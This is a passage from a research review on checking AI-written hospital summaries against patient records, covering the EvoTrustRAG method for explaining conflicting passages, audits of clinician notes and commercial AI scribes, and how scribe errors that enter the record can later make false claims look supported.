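The effect of the template rule is the one that Hooman and colleagues measured, with about four false findings for each extra true one.

#### Finding the reason for a conflict

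Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, try to work out why two passages disagree before deciding what to do with them. Their program sorts conflicts into genuine updates, possible tampering with either passage, and conflicts that it can't explain. The score for an update is:

E = t × g

Here t measures how clearly the text puts one fact before the other, and g measures how clearly a specific event connects them. Both run from 0 to 1. The program also gives each fact a suspicion score, which rises when its supporting passages merely repeat one another or don't fit related facts. It accepts the highest-scoring explanation if that score is at least 0.75 and at least 0.25 above the next one. Otherwise it leaves the conflict unresolved.

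In the pneumonia example, Wednesday's note might record that the scan ruled out Monday's diagnosis. Then t and g could both be 1, giving E = 1. If neither fact looked suspicious, the program would accept the update, keep both facts and mark Monday's as history. If Wednesday's note contained only "no pneumonia", g might be 0.25. E would then be too low to accept the update, so the program would pass both facts on with a warning that they conflict.

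On general questions with conflicting passages, EvoTrustRAG answered 81.4% correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. It was also better at identifying the causes of 2,400 conflicts that the researchers constructed, with a macro F1 of 79.1% against 72.2%. Without the option of leaving a conflict unresolved, its macro F1 fell to 66.8%. This caution also led it to answer fewer questions in another part of the test, 82.7% compared with 89.8% for the earlier method.

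Tampering is probably rare in hospital records, but pasting a mistake has a similar effect, because many passages then repeat the same value with the same explanation. The method might therefore help with copied errors, but Nie and colleagues didn't test it on patient records, and it can't recover the truth if the search returns only the false version. VERGE handled conflicts within one note. Neither result shows how much such rules would improve verdicts based on a whole hospital record.

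#### When the notes agree and are wrong

No rule for resolving conflicts helps if every note contains the same mistake. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note. Many were omissions, which are often reasonable in a short note, but others were errors or left out doubts expressed in the consultation. In one consultation, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis in the note.

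A summary that repeated the definite diagnosis would pass a check against the note. Only the transcript, or another source closer to the event, could show that the note had left out the doubt. For measurements, that source can be the original laboratory result or medication order.

### When model-written notes become evidence

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recorded consultation. Once a clinician has signed the note, it becomes part of the record, and a verifier would extract facts from it as from any other note. The verifier could then treat a scribe's mistake as evidence for another model's statement.

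In a separate audit, Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where nobody could have examined the patient. If one of those notes recorded a normal abdomen and a later summary repeated it, the judge would find a matching fact and return Supported.

Of the 565 notes in that audit, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The share was 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates, which would have been filled in beforehand from a real patient record. These figures measure how often the drafts were wrong. They don't measure how many mistakes a clinician would correct before signing, or how many would later pass a check because they had become part of the record.

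A verifier may get only one good chance to catch such a mistake. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 unsupported claims and the verifier catches 70. If the other 30 enter the record, the record will support them when the next summary repeats them, and even a perfect verifier would have to accept them.

This effect can't appear in Chung and colleagues' results, because their notes predate model-written clinical text and each patient's evidence excludes the final discharge summary. For similar protection, a hospital would have to keep a draft, and any note copied from it, out of the evidence used to check that draft.

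It could also label each note that a model drafted and link its statements to the transcript, test result or earlier note behind them. The verifier could check the original source and use the drafted note only to find it. Excluding every model-drafted note would be simpler, but it would discard information that clinicians had checked and corrected. As models draft more notes, the verifier would have less and less evidence and would label more correct statements Not Addressed.
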